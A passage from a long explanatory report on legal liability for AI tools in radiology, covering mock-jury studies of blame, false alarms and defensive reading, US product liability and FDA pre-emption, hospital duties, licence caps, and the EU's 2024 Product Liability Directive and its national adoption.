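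When the radiologist read the scan twice, once without AI and then with it, blame fell to about the same level as in the earlier group, which read about a case without AI. People can't have been punishing passive deference to the machine, which is how Carey's article interprets the single reading, because the radiologist had rejected the machine's advice. Perhaps they saw a first opinion formed without AI as a sign of care. The summary of the study, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, acknowledges that the early opinion may have mattered rather than the second reading.

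Juries may give radiologists more credit for reading a scan before seeing the AI's result than the effect on accuracy justifies. In the Milan mammography experiment, reading first barely reduced how often radiologists followed wrong AI advice. A hospital that adopts double reading could therefore become easier to defend in court without catching many more bleeds.

Other experiments tested treatment decisions. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave 2,000 American adults one of four versions of the chemotherapy case. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

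When the AI recommended standard care, Americans rated doctors who accepted the advice 5.45 on average and those who rejected it 4.74. When it recommended something unusual, the ratings were nearly equal, at 5.16 and 5.03. German doctors also rated accepting standard advice above rejecting it, at 6.03 against 5.31. Doctors were rated lowest when they rejected advice that agreed with ordinary practice, and a radiologist who overrides a flag on a visible bleed is in a similar position.

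### How far to trust the verdicts

Participants were assigned to versions at random, so if 75% of one group and 53% of another blame the radiologist, the difference in how the radiologist worked very probably caused the gap.

The percentages don't predict how often patients win. Participants read a short account in which the radiologist was always wrong and the patient always came to harm, whereas real jurors hear experts argue about the scan and then deliberate together. Tacconelli and colleagues also told participants to assume that the treatment had caused the harm, so no case in their study could fail on causation.

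AJMC (2026) adds that nobody has tested whether reading twice reduces blame when the AI misses the bleed too. The experiments with lay jurors matter less in England, where judges decide, and in Germany. The German doctors in Tacconelli and colleagues' study stand in for court-appointed experts, but they came from university hospitals and may have had less courtroom experience than the experts judges choose.

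Still, lawyers settle cases partly by guessing what a jury would do, so public attitudes can affect payments in cases that never reach court.

### False flags and defensive reading

A tool that does not match expert radiologists may raise many false alarms, and the radiologist has to document disagreeing with each one. Suppose software reads 1,000 emergency head CTs, 50 of which show a bleed, and flags 45 of those. At 90% specificity, it also flags 95 scans without a bleed, so 68% of its flags are wrong. At 98% specificity, it flags only 19 scans without a bleed, so 30% of its flags are wrong.

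If the radiologist wrongly dismisses one of the 45 real bleeds, a jury that knows only that the software was right may think this careless. It won't hear about the 95 correct overrides, because correct reports don't lead to lawsuits. A hospital that has measured its own false alarms can tell the jury how common they are, but it may then have to explain why it kept a tool whose alarms were wrong about two times out of three.

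The radiologist can avoid this risk by deferring to the software or ordering another test. Bernstein worries that doctors will practise such defensive medicine, and his colleague Grayson Baird told Penn State that patients then bear the anxiety and discomfort of the extra tests. Repeating the scan after every false flag would mean 95 needless scans per 1,000 patients with the weaker tool and 19 with the better one, and would delay treatment for stroke patients.

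These tests cost far more than the claims they might prevent. The average payment on American radiology claims was $344,197 between 2010 and 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs*. At Strong's rate of one claim per 100,000 studies, that comes to about $3.44 per study before legal costs, even if every claim ended in a payment. But the patient or insurer pays for the scan, and the radiologist faces the lawsuit.

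Some fear of contradicting an accurate tool might improve radiologists' decisions, since they gave the software's evidence too little weight in the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. With a poor tool, that fear would lead them to accept too many false flags. Fear of a lawsuit may also help explain why American radiologists came to reject far fewer of a clot detector's flags.

Neither the law nor the jurors' reactions give radiologists a similar new reason to look harder when the software flags nothing. The mock jurors were no harsher on a radiologist who missed the bleed along with the AI than on one who missed it reading without AI. Yet the British mammogram readers missed many more cancers when the software failed to flag them than when they read unaided.

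### When not using a tool could be a breach

A patient might one day argue that a radiologist was negligent for reading without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* concludes that reading without AI is not yet negligent. The radiologist Saurabh Jha told MDedge that doing so could become a legal risk if, for example, AI became part of the standard of care for finding lung clots, but that "We're not at that stage yet". In focus groups with 18 American and European surgeons, participants didn't regard AI as part of the current standard of care, but many expected it to become so, according to Medical Economics (2025).

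Courts usually look at what competent doctors actually do, so the standard of care would probably change one task at a time, as specialist societies recommended a tool and most hospitals adopted it. In 1974, however, the Supreme Court of Washington State found eye doctors negligent for not testing a young patient's eye pressure. The profession didn't then routinely test people under 40, but the court reasoned that the test was cheap and harmless. Other American courts have rarely followed that ruling, and its reasoning fits AI poorly as long as false flags lead to further scans and treatment delays.

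On current evidence, the patient with the brain bleed would have a weak claim over the lack of AI software. The program that Savage and colleagues tested on head CTs did not make radiologists more accurate. The patient would also have to prove that the software would have flagged this bleed and that the radiologist would have believed it. Running the software on the stored scan could settle only the first point.

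The claim would be stronger if the hospital required staff to use the tool and the radiologist had switched it off. The patient could then cite the hospital's policy as evidence of what careful colleagues did. NHS Resolution says the likely points of dispute include whether the clinician used the AI in line with guidance and training.

### What insurers and professional bodies advise

NHS Resolution advises clinicians to record why they followed or overrode the software, and hospitals to record which version was in use. Writing a half-minute note on each of the 95 false flags in the example would take about 48 minutes per 1,000 scans. A note such as "marked area unchanged since last year's scan" would help to show that the radiologist had looked at the area, but not that they had read it correctly.

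vRad runs its AI only after the radiologist has signed the report, so that the software can't bias the first reading. If the two disagree, a second radiologist reviews the case and can send it back, but the first radiologist makes the final decision. This costs extra time only on disagreements. Bernstein and colleagues didn't test it on jurors, who might be harsher on a radiologist who kept a wrong report after both a machine and a colleague had questioned it.

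In 2019, Price and colleagues advised American doctors to find out what their insurance covers. In England, NHS Resolution covers staff who use unapproved AI when treating NHS patients as part of their job, such as a radiologist who asks a chatbot about a difficult scan. It does not pay to defend them against criminal charges of gross negligence. The Medical Protection Society, which supports doctors facing claims, warns that clinicians could bear all the legal responsibility for a defective AI system, according to New Law Journal's *Medics ring alarm on hidden clinical negligence cost of AI*.

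In November 2026 the American Medical Association, the largest doctors' organisation in the United States, called for laws to shield doctors from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient. Doctors have reason to want this, since Johns Hopkins researchers cited by Bettelheim found that people consistently blamed doctors more than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. Such a shield could help a radiologist who missed a bleed because the software had cleared the scan. It would probably not help one who overrode a correct flag, because the software would not have caused the injury.

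## When are the maker and the hospital liable, and who is if no radiologist looked?

A patient whose cancer goes unreported can also sue the company that made the software and the hospital that bought it. In the United States, claims against the software company are probably the hardest to win. In AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026), the Seton Hall law professor Brian Sheppard says such companies usually face little legal risk, "leaving individual practitioners in hospitals holding the bag". Claims against makers will soon be easier in Europe.

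### Suing an American software maker

In a product liability claim, the patient argues that the product was defective, whether or not the radiologist was careless. American courts recognise defects of manufacture, design and warning.

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a cracked wire in one pacemaker. Every copy of a program is the same, so a manufacturing defect claim rarely fits software unless an installation went wrong.

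A design defect affects every unit, and the patient usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm. Training adjusts millions of numbers in a machine-learning program, and the patient can't point to any single one as the mistake. The patient can propose a lower threshold instead, but the maker will answer that it causes more false alarms. In the invented screening programme, the lower threshold found eight more cancers but raised 297 more false alarms, so a jury could reasonably prefer the original setting. If a newer version catches the tumour, federal courts generally don't let the patient use that improvement to prove a defect, because companies might then be afraid to improve their products.

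Failure-to-warn claims fit software best. If a maker knows that its program misses more cancers on one brand of mammography machine and doesn't tell hospitals, a patient whose cancer was missed can point to a specific omission.

The maker may also argue that its software isn't a product, because product liability law traditionally applied to physical goods. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that a program that scored defendants' risk for bail decisions was not a product under New Jersey law. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims go ahead against the chatbot company Character Technologies. The case for treating an image-reading tool as a product is stronger than for either of these, since the FDA already regulates it as a medical device.

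### When the maker has warned the doctor

Under the learned intermediary rule, which most American states apply to prescription drugs and many medical devices, a maker meets its duty to warn by giving adequate information to the doctor. It doesn't have to warn the patient, because the doctor weighs the risks for that patient. So if a company tells radiologists that its clot detector often misses small clots, it has a good defence when a radiologist relies on an all-clear and misses a small clot.

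The defence fails if the warning was vague or left out a known weakness. But the patient must also show that a proper warning would have changed what the radiologist did. Experiments on automation bias help the maker on this point. In one, clinicians followed wrong advice even after the researchers told them the system was unreliable.

The rule makes much less sense when no doctor looks at the image. In *Davis v. Wyeth* (1968) and *Reyes v. Wyeth* (1974), federal appeals courts held that a polio vaccine's maker had to make sure that warnings reached the people vaccinated in mass programmes, since no doctor was making an individual judgment about them. A company whose software clears mammograms without a radiologist could face the same argument, and would be wise to have the screening invitation letter explain how often the software misses cancer.

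### Why FDA clearance doesn't block a lawsuit

A 1976 federal law bars states from imposing requirements on medical devices that are "different from, or in addition to" federal ones. A jury that awards damages for a bad design in effect imposes such a requirement, so makers argue that the law blocks the lawsuit. Lawyers call this pre-emption.

Whether the argument works depends mostly on how the device reached the market. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), Lora Lohr sued after her pacemaker's wire failed and she needed emergency surgery. The FDA had cleared the wire through the 510(k) route. The Supreme Court let her claims proceed because the FDA had not required that particular design and had only found it equivalent to older ones. The court noted that a 510(k) review took 20 hours on average, compared with 1,200 hours for premarket approval.

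In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery after his doctor inflated it beyond its rated pressure. The FDA had given the catheter premarket approval, which meant it had reviewed the design and labelling in detail and the maker couldn't change them without permission. The court held that federal law blocked the family's claims. Patients can still sue over a device with premarket approval if the maker broke the FDA's own requirements, for example by making it differently from the approved design.

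Nearly all the AI tools on the FDA's list came through the 510(k) route, so their makers generally can't use clearance to block a claim. But courts have blocked claims where an FDA rule for a class II device sets out a specific warning and the patient wanted a different one. A maker of reading software could try the same argument using the special controls on its labelling. A patient also can't sue a company for misleading the FDA to get clearance, because the Supreme Court left that to the agency in *Buckman* (2001).

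This protection can have little to do with how much a tool helps patients. Early marking software for mammograms had premarket approval from 1998, which gave its makers a strong defence against lawsuits for two decades while researchers were finding no benefit to patients. The FDA moved this type of tool to class II in 2020, so makers of new ones no longer get that defence, even though the newer tools are probably better.

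Harrison.ai's proposal to skip the 510(k) for some products wouldn't have protected the company from claims either. It would have made the safety of the company's later tools depend more on lawsuits.

### The hospital's own duties

A hospital is liable for the negligence of the radiologists it employs. Many American radiologists belong to independent groups, but courts often hold a hospital liable for their negligence too if the patient reasonably believed they were hospital staff, as an emergency patient usually would.

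Hospitals also have duties of their own. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court listed four, which other states have adopted in part. A hospital must keep its facilities and equipment safe and adequate, choose competent doctors, oversee the people who practise in it, and adopt and enforce proper rules for patient care. The first and last apply most easily to software. A hospital that installs a tool without checking that it works on its scanners, or has no rule about who reviews the tool's failures, is open to a claim even if each radiologist behaved reasonably. Nicholson Price, the law professor who worked on the scheme of eight scenarios, advises doctors to press for rigorous vetting of outside AI products before purchase, as Ridley reports. A patient's lawyer could cite the American College of Radiology's practice parameter as evidence of what careful hospitals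 do.

The patient still has to show that a proper test would have prevented the harm. Suppose a hospital lets a program clear mammograms alone without testing it locally, and it behaves as the Swiss one did on images from Philips machines. There, resetting the threshold from 23 to 16 recovered four of the 12 cancers the program had missed. If a woman knows only that the software missed her cancer, the chance that the lack of a test harmed her is therefore about one in three, which is too low to prove her claim.

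Her own score would settle whether a local test would have led to a recall. A score of 18 would mean that it would have, and a score of 5 that it wouldn't. An expert can get that score by running the software again if the hospital kept her mammogram and the version of the program it used. Nobody can exactly repeat a radiologist's original reading, so causation may be easier to prove against a hospital that used software, provided it kept the records.

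### Contracts that move the loss

Patients don't sign the contract between the maker and the hospital, so it can't take away their claims. It does affect which of the two ends up paying.

Software licences often cap the maker's liability at a year's fees and state that all clinical decisions belong to the user. If a hospital pays $60,000 a year for a tool and a missed cancer leads to a payment of $344,197, the average for American radiology claims, the maker would pay at most $60,000 under such a cap. The hospital or its insurer would have to pay the other $284,000, even if the software was mostly to blame. The Alabama developer who escaped a wrongful-death claim relied on a licence of this kind.

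Large hospital groups can negotiate better terms, but a small practice usually gets the standard contract. If a tool's accuracy is still uncertain, a buyer should at least ask the maker to pay for claims caused by defects it knew about, and to give access to logs and old versions of the software.

Some contracts also forbid customers to discuss a product's faults. The American Medical Association believes insurers shouldn't pay for AI with such gag clauses, and that whoever imposes or enforces one should be liable for any harm, according to the policy text reprinted in *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026). It also believes anyone who requires doctors to use a tool in a way that prevents them from reducing its risks should be liable. The association lobbies for these positions, but courts don't have to follow them.

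### Europe's new directive

The EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024 replaces one from 1985. Under both, a maker must pay for harm from a defective product even if it took every care. Lawyers argued for decades about whether the old directive covered software. The new one covers apps, cloud services and AI systems (Nicolas 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*).

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), the original text said 9 December by mistake. Earlier products stay under the old rules, but software that is substantially modified by an update counts as newly supplied. If a maker adds autonomous reading to an older marking tool in 2027, the new rules would probably apply to that tool.

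A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Nobody can expect a reader to find every cancer, so a single miss doesn't prove a defect. A court needs something to compare the tool with, and for software that reports alone the obvious comparison is the radiologists it replaces. Judges could therefore come to require that the software match radiologists, which no regulator makes a general condition of sale. They might demand more, because the EU's Court of Justice held in a 2015 case about pacemakers that patients are entitled to expect a particularly high level of safety from such devices. It also held that if a series of devices has a potential defect, a court may treat each one as defective without proof that it failed. A program proven to often miss one type of tumour seems similar, since every copy has the same weakness.

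A maker might argue that its tool only gives information. In 2021 the same court ruled that a newspaper was not a defective product, although it had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes and a reader had followed the advice. That defence seems weak for software, which the directive names as a product.

### Getting the evidence

The directive helps a patient most with proof, because she can't inspect the software. Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. Reed Smith notes that courts must be able to require the evidence in an understandable form, so the maker may have to compile or sort existing material. The patient could ask for her mammogram's score, the threshold, the software version, and the maker's results on similar tumours.

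If the maker doesn't disclose what the court ordered, the court must presume the product defective. It must also do so if the patient shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, list further presumptions:

| What the patient shows | What the court may presume |
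|---|---|
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage | A defect |
| A defect, and damage of a kind typically consistent with it | That the defect caused the damage |
| Excessive technical difficulty in proving the case despite disclosure, and a likely defect or link | The defect, the causal link or both |

The maker can rebut all of these presumptions. The one for obvious malfunctions would cover a program that skipped half the images, but hardly one that scored a faint tumour too low. The presumption for excessive difficulty matters more, and the directive's preamble gives machine learning and innovative medical devices as examples of the complexity that can make a claim this hard to prove.

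The rules on evidence require a maker to disclose only what it has. A maker that deletes its logs after a month, as the monitoring platform at the two NHS trusts does, may have nothing to hand over. It is unclear whether a court would then presume a defect.

Makers also remain liable after the sale while they control the software, including for failing to supply the updates needed to keep it safe. This could cover drift, so if a scanner's new software makes an AI tool less accurate, the tool's maker may have to fix the tool or pay compensation. Under the directive, releasing a better version doesn't by itself prove that the earlier one was defective.

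If the maker is outside the EU, patients can sue the importer and in some cases the distributor or online platform. A hospital can count as the maker if it substantially rebuilds a tool outside the original maker's control or develops its own for use on patients, but not if it only uses a tool it bought.

The time limit is especially important for missed cancers. It is normally ten years after the product's sale, but the directive extends it to 25 years for injuries that stay hidden, as Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* mentions.

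### Which countries have adopted it

The directive doesn't apply directly, so each country has to write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and many are late. The table uses Reed Smith's August count, updated for Germany and Austria from Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

| Progress | Countries |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Hungary, Croatia, Lithuania, Germany (published 27 October) |
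| Draft law prepared by August | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps by August | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress by August | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Some of these countries will have made progress since August. Austria consulted on a draft until 12 November, but the government had not sent parliament a bill by 4 December. Until a late country writes the directive into its own law, a patient there generally can't rely on it against a private company, though courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. The patient might have a claim against the state for the delay.

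The national laws also differ. A maker can usually escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and several others keep this defence, while Finland's draft leaves it out. If a program had a blind spot that no available test could have revealed, a Finnish woman could win a case that a German woman would lose. Reed Smith adds that the Finnish and Swedish drafts may make it easier to presume a defect, and that courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this.

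CMS's *Transposition Time* notes that Northern Ireland must also adopt the directive. The rest of the United Kingdom keeps a 1987 law based on the old directive, and the status of software under that law remains uncertain.

### The proposal the EU dropped

The product directive doesn't help a patient who blames the hospital for using a sound tool badly. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive for fault-based claims. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law, according to Stanciuc's *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026).

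In October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. The Act regulates how companies and hospitals behave, but it doesn't give injured patients a right to compensation. For now, a patient with a claim against a hospital depends on ordinary national law, and countries differ a good deal in how much evidence a patient can obtain.

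### When no radiologist looked

Suppose software reports a woman's screening mammogram as normal, with no radiologist reading it. Two years later she finds a lump, and the old image shows a faint mass in the same place. She can't claim that a radiologist misread the image negligently, because no radiologist read it.

She could sue the screening programme, but using certified software within its approved purpose is probably not careless in itself. She would need to show a more specific failure, such as ignoring a warning from the monitoring system or using the tool outside its purpose. Vara's certificate covers only organised screening, The Next Web reports, so a clinic that used the software to clear a woman with a lump would have serious difficulty defending itself.

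Patients could also sue the notified body that certified the software. After a French company sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone, women sued the German body that had certified its quality system. The Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that EU law doesn't by itself make such a body liable to patients but leaves the question to national law. The Paris appeal court found the German body negligent in 2021. The failure in that case was far clearer than a program missing one cancer in thousands of mammograms.

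That leaves the maker, and the American company Digital Diagnostics, formerly IDx, has long accepted liability. *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI*, by its founder Michael Abramoff and his colleagues Tobey and Char, defines autonomous AI as a system that makes clinical decisions without human oversight and whose creator assumes medical liability. IDx bought insurance to cover injuries to patients, according to ITNonline. The American Medical Association's policy is also that developers of autonomous systems must accept liability for misdiagnosis and carry suitable insurance.

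This arrangement puts the cost on the company that can improve the software. It also helps sell the software, because a family doctor who buys an autonomous eye test doesn't want to answer for a specialist's diagnosis. But a company can promise to accept liability without specifying which misses it will pay for. IDx-DR misses roughly one in eight of the people it is meant to detect, and its maker presumably doesn't regard every miss as a valid claim. A small company may also go out of business before the cancers appear, so a programme should require insurance that outlasts the contract.

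The screening programme could take on the liability instead. It chooses the threshold, decides how to use the time saved, and still exists years later when the missed cancers come to light. It is fair to ask a public programme that saves money by not having radiologists read some mammograms to compensate the women harmed as a result. The programme could then recover the money from the maker where the software was defective. However, the programme can't correct the model itself, and a maker whose contract caps its liability would have less reason to do so.

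### Paying without finding fault

Some countries compensate patients without determining who was to blame. Sweden requires care providers to carry patient injury insurance. For a wrong diagnosis, the insurer pays if someone overlooked observable signs of disease or interpreted them in a way that departed from accepted practice. The test depends on what a competent reader would have seen in the image, so it would work almost unchanged for software.

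Hindsight could distort the answer, as it does whenever radiologists review old mammograms knowing the outcome. An insurer could avoid this by mixing the woman's mammogram with those of healthy women and asking several radiologists to read them all.

New Zealand's public accident scheme covers many injuries from treatment, including those caused by failures of diagnosis, and in exchange patients generally can't sue for compensation.

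The United States has a narrower model for childhood vaccines. In the 1980s, lawsuits drove up prices and pushed several makers out of the market, so Congress set up a compensation fund, paid for by a tax on each dose. A similar levy on each image that software clears alone would be simple to collect, but large compared with the cost of having radiologists read the image. On a rough estimate from PRAIM, one in 7,800 women whose mammograms the software tagged as normal had a cancer that radiologists caught and the software alone would have missed. Paying each of these women the average American settlement would require about $44 per cleared mammogram. Having two radiologists read that mammogram takes one to two minutes, or perhaps $2 to $3 of their time at British pay.

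European payments are usually much smaller, and many of the women would suffer no lasting harm from a late diagnosis. But even at a tenth of the levy, compensation would cost more than the human reading that the software replaced. A programme that had to pay for these misses would have good reason to keep a human reader if it could find one. The estimate is based on only 20 cancers, and the software's certified setting may be more cautious than the one in the study.

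### Would liability keep unready tools off the market?

Liability alone would be a poor way to keep weak tools out of use. Strong estimates that American radiologists face one claim for about every 4,000 errors, and patients would be even less likely to notice a program's errors if nobody had looked at the image. Claims would also come late, because a company could sell a weak tool for several years before the first missed cancers reached a court. Researchers with cancer registries would probably spot the problem sooner, as they did with CAD.

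Lawsuits also punish only some mistakes. A woman whose cancer the software missed has a claim, while one who had a needless biopsy rarely does, and an overdiagnosed woman doesn't know she was harmed. A maker worried about lawsuits would therefore lower the software's threshold for flagging cancer and accept many more false alarms.

Strict liability could delay good tools as well. Suppose two radiologists miss 20 of the programme's 80 cancers and the software misses only 15. Courts might find the radiologists careless in two of their 20 cases. If the maker had to pay for all 15 of the software's misses, with no credit for the extra cancers it found, the software would cost far more in compensation, and the programme might keep the radiologists even though they miss more cancers.

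One way round this is to hold the maker liable only when a panel of radiologists, reading blind, would have caught the cancer. That still leaves some bias against software, because a program can find more cancers than radiologists overall but miss a few that any of them would have seen, and patients would find those misses the hardest to forgive.

Maker liability is a more useful check once a regulator has seen a proper comparison of the tool with radiologists. The threat of a claim then gives the maker a reason to keep monitoring the tool, fix its blind spots and tell hospitals about them. But if a tuberculosis program serves a district with no radiologist, the same threat might lead the maker not to sell there, and then no one would read the images.
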